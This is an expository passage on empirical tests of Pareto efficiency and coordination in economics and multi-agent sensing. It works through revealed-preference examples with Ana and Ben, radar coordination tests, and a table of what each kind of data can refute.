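Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) argue for treating efficiency as coordination in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, a tutorial on drones. They reason that drones that simply maximized their own utilities would act independently, so coordination requires something that links them. Their link is a shared limit on how precisely a radar can track the group. But dividing that limit into fixed allowances before the flight removes the link, and the outcome is still efficient by the first welfare theorem.

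The tutorial also describes Pareto optimality informally as a situation in which no agent can gain, without hurting another, by changing only its own action. Every Nash equilibrium meets that description, including the one in which Ana and Ben each work one hour in their garden, though both would prefer that they each work two. The tutorial then gives the standard formal definition, which excludes such cases.

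Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, defend Pareto efficiency as the "weakest possible useful notion of collective optimality". It doesn't require the agents to share a goal, but it rules out waste. This is a good reason to use efficiency as a standard of performance, but it doesn't justify inferring that efficient agents communicate or have a common controller.

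Testing for equilibrium as well wouldn't settle the matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* gives a test for Nash equilibrium in games with a concave potential, and warns that any data might pass a test that covered all games. Radars with separate allowances and private objectives pass the concave-potential test too, because the sum of their utilities is a potential.

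If the radars pass the test, the operator can reasonably treat each one as if it had a stable objective and forecast how it would respond to new manoeuvres. The way the radars divide their power is better evidence of coordination than a pass. If each radar has a fixed power allowance, its share of the total stays constant. If the shares change while the total stays at the limit, something probably links the radars, although a schedule agreed in advance would produce the same pattern.

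### When there are no prices

Efficiency is almost impossible to refute without prices, which show what else a group could have bought. Bachmann (2006), in *Testable Implications of Pareto Efficiency and Individualrationality*, studies people who bring goods to a market, trade them and take home what they receive. He finds that efficiency alone requires only that no goods go to waste.

Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, summarize the reason. Suppose each person's utility is the number of apples plus the number of loaves they have. The utilities then add up to the total number of items, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and every way of dividing the goods is efficient. Small adjustments can make the utilities smooth and strictly concave without changing this conclusion.

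Bachmann shows that efficiency becomes testable when combined with individual rationality, which means that nobody ends up worse off than they would be with the goods they brought.

| | Ana brings | Ana takes home | Ben brings | Ben takes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Day 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Day 3 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

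On day 1, Ana accepts one loaf for two apples. On day 2, Ben gives two loaves for two apples. On day 3 they don't trade, although both would have gained if Ben had given Ana one and a half loaves for two apples. Ana would have had (1, 3.5), half a loaf more than the (1, 3) she accepted on day 1. Ben would have had (3, 2.5), half a loaf more than the (3, 2) he accepted on day 2.

Day 3 was therefore inefficient if the trades were voluntary. If someone had ordered Ana and Ben to trade, we could infer nothing about their preferences from the first two days. The three days could then all have been efficient, for example if each person's utility was the number of apples plus the number of loaves they had.

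### When the analyst knows prices and incomes

In a competitive market equilibrium, people buy the best bundle they can afford at common prices, and the total they want equals the total available. Brown and Matzkin showed in 1996 that an analyst can refute this theory without seeing what anyone bought, provided the analyst knows the prices and either each person's income or what each person brought to the market. Earlier work by Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu had led many economists to think that the theory had hardly any testable implications, since almost any set of prices could be an equilibrium.

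A small market with only Ana and Ben illustrates how.

| | Prices | Ana brings | Ben brings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | (1, 5) |
| Second day | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (5, 1) |

Ana's goods are worth 5 each day, so in equilibrium she takes home goods worth 5. On the first day the market has only one apple, so she takes home at most one apple and at least two loaves. Any such bundle would have cost at most 4 at the second day's prices. Anything she could have taken home on the second day would also have cost at most 4 at the first day's prices. Ana therefore violates GARP whichever bundles she took home, so the data rule out equilibrium with stable preferences.

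These observations are consistent with efficiency. If Ana and Ben had pooled their goods, Ana could have consumed everything on the first day and Ben everything on the second, and neither would have revealed conflicting preferences. The contradiction arises because the equilibrium hypothesis requires Ana to consume goods worth exactly what she brought.

With more people or more observations, Brown and Matzkin's approach leads to inequalities that multiply unknowns together. An algorithm can decide in finite time whether these inequalities have a solution, but they don't give a simple description of the data that fit. An earlier version of *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) gives such a description for a different kind of data. If the analyst knows what each person has bought in the past and what they now bring to the market, its conditions identify which prices could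 be equilibrium prices.

### Which allocations could be efficient?

Governments often want to judge an arrangement before adopting it, and Chambers and Echenique's main result applies here. The analyst knows some of each person's past purchases, which must satisfy GARP, and considers one proposed allocation of goods.

Suppose the proposal gives Ana (3, 1) and Ben (1, 3). Ana once bought (1, 3) for 7 at prices (1, 2), when (3, 1) would have cost 5. Ben once bought (3, 1) for 7 at prices (2, 1), when (1, 3) would have cost 5. Each strictly prefers the bundle the other would get, so swapping them would make both better off with the same goods. The proposal is therefore inefficient under any utility functions that fit their purchases.

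In general, the analyst compares bundles using past purchases, chains of revealed preferences and the assumption that more is better. Chambers and Echenique also allow mixtures. Bundle x beats bundle y if x is a mixture of bundles that are each revealed preferred to y, and strictly beats it if at least one of those preferences is strict. An allocation empirically dominates the proposal if it uses no more of any good and gives everyone a bundle that beats their proposed one, strictly so for at least one person.

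Chambers and Echenique prove that the proposal is Pareto optimal for some increasing, concave utilities that fit everyone's purchases if and only if no other allocation empirically dominates it. Any such utilities would rank a dominating allocation above the proposal, which proves one direction. To prove the converse, they look for a single list of prices at which each person could have chosen their proposed bundle, and add these prices and that bundle to the person's record as a new observation. The resulting inequalities are linear. If they have no solution, linear programming duality yields an allocation that dominates the proposal.

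A proposal can pass only because the analyst knows too little. If Ben had no recorded purchases, the analyst couldn't rule out that he would refuse to swap (1, 3) for (3, 1), so the proposal might be efficient.

Passing proposals one at a time can also be misleading. We can retell an example from Chambers and Echenique with Ana and Ben. Ana has no recorded purchases. Ben has made four purchases, spending 4 each time. He bought (1, 2) and (0, 4) at prices (2, 1), and (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2). There are two proposals.

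| | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 1 apple | 4 loaves |
| Proposal B | 1 loaf | 4 apples |

Since Ben bought (1, 2) and (0, 4) from the same budget, he likes them equally. He likes (1.5, 2.5) more than (0, 4), because it contains more of both goods than (1, 2). The bundle (1, 3) lies between (0, 4) and (1.5, 2.5), so with a concave utility function he also likes it more than (0, 4). Under proposal A, Ben would therefore gladly give Ana a loaf for her apple. Proposal A is efficient only if Ana would refuse, which means she prefers an apple to a loaf. By the same reasoning, proposal B is efficient only if she prefers a loaf to an apple.

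Either proposal could be efficient, but not both. Testing each allocation separately is therefore not enough to show that a group is always efficient. Testing them together is harder, because each allocation needs its own supporting prices and the inequalities are no longer linear. Chambers and Echenique solve the problem only for quasilinear utility, where an extra unit of money is always worth the same.

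They also put bounds on how inefficient an allocation is. Their measure, which Debreu proposed in 1951, is the smallest share of the total goods that could keep everyone as well off as they are now. A value of 0.9 means that a better division could do this with a tenth less of every good. Unlike the Pareto gap, this measures waste in terms of people's own preferences.

### Reading a failure

When a group fails a test of efficiency, the analyst can conclude that either efficiency or at least one of the test's other assumptions is false. Each of those other assumptions needs to be checked separately.

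- Preferences may have changed. As with some of the Russian couples, there may be a date that splits the record into two parts that each pass. An event at that date, such as an illness, would support this explanation, but the analyst should also find out how many arbitrary splits would have worked equally well.
- The group may have more members than the analyst assumed. Any record passes with enough members, so running the test with an extra one is informative only if there is independent evidence of that person, such as a known lodger.
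- The recorded constraints may be wrong. If the contradiction depends on a bundle that the group supposedly could have afforded, the analyst should check whether a quota or a credit limit ruled it out.
- The analyst may have assumed the wrong externalities. It is worth repeating the test with doubtful goods, such as a car, as public. If one member's consumption harms another, the analyst needs a joint test of everyone's actions instead, like the one for agents with separate linear constraints.

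Constraints can also be hard to see. *Testing the Pareto Efficiency of Household Resource Allocations* (2008) accepts Christopher Udry's 1996 finding that many West African households allocated their resources inefficiently, but argues that these households might still have been maximizing a welfare function that always favours making one member better off when no other is made worse off. To refute this, an economist would have to show that the allocation was not a second-best optimum, the best the household could achieve given further limits on what it could do.

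If neither Ana nor Ben can see how long the other works in their garden, a promise to work for two hours may not be credible, and one hour each might be the best arrangement they can sustain. An analyst who records only their available hours will call this arrangement inefficient, but it may be the best remaining option if the analyst also requires that neither person can gain by secretly working less.

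Noise can also cause a failure. In their 2023 paper on radars, Snow and Krishnamurthy calculate the smallest slack that would make the noisy measurements pass. If the radars are coordinating, this slack can't exceed the largest effect of the noise on any comparison between two periods. The operator simulates the noise many times and rejects coordination if, say, fewer than 5% of the simulations produce an effect at least as large as this slack. If the model of the noise is correct, the test wrongly rejects coordinating radars at most 5% of the time.

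The guarantee works in only one direction. Snow and Krishnamurthy also state that radars must be coordinating if the slack is within the range of the noise, but this doesn't follow, because large errors can hide a real contradiction. In their simulation, the detector became more likely to reject even the coordinating radars as the noise shrank towards zero, contrary to the guarantee. They don't identify the cause, but a likely one is numerical error, since a tiny slack left by the software would be larger than almost any effect of such small noise. An operator with very accurate measurements should therefore allow for numerical error as well as noise.

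### What different data can settle

The table below shows whether each kind of data can refute a hypothesis and which rival explanations an analyst can then distinguish from it. "Separate shoppers" are people like Eva and Finn, who face the same prices and each spend their own money.

| Data | Hypothesis | Can the data refute it? | Rivals the analyst can distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's total purchases and prices | Efficient group, varying weights | Yes, but for a couple only with at least three goods and three observations | A single consumer, if the totals violate GARP; never separate shoppers |
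| A group's total purchases and prices | Efficient group, fixed weights | Yes | Some separate shoppers |
| Each member's private consumption and prices | Efficient group, varying weights | Yes | Members who choose inconsistently; never separate shoppers |
| Private consumption, public goods and prices | Efficient group, varying weights | Yes | Some groups whose members pay for public goods separately |
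| Goods brought and taken home, no prices | Efficient exchange | Only if goods go to waste | None that use all the goods |
| Goods brought and taken home, no prices | Efficient and voluntary exchange | Yes | Some missed opportunities to trade |
| Prices and the goods each person brought | Competitive equilibrium | Yes | Some groups that pool their goods |
| Each person's past purchases | One proposed allocation is efficient | Yes | Proposals that are inefficient under all utilities that fit |
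| Market price and each firm's output | Maximum joint profit | No | None, including Cournot competition |
| Actions under separate constraints that are shifted copies | Social optimum | Only if agents leave capacity unused | None that exhaust the constraints |
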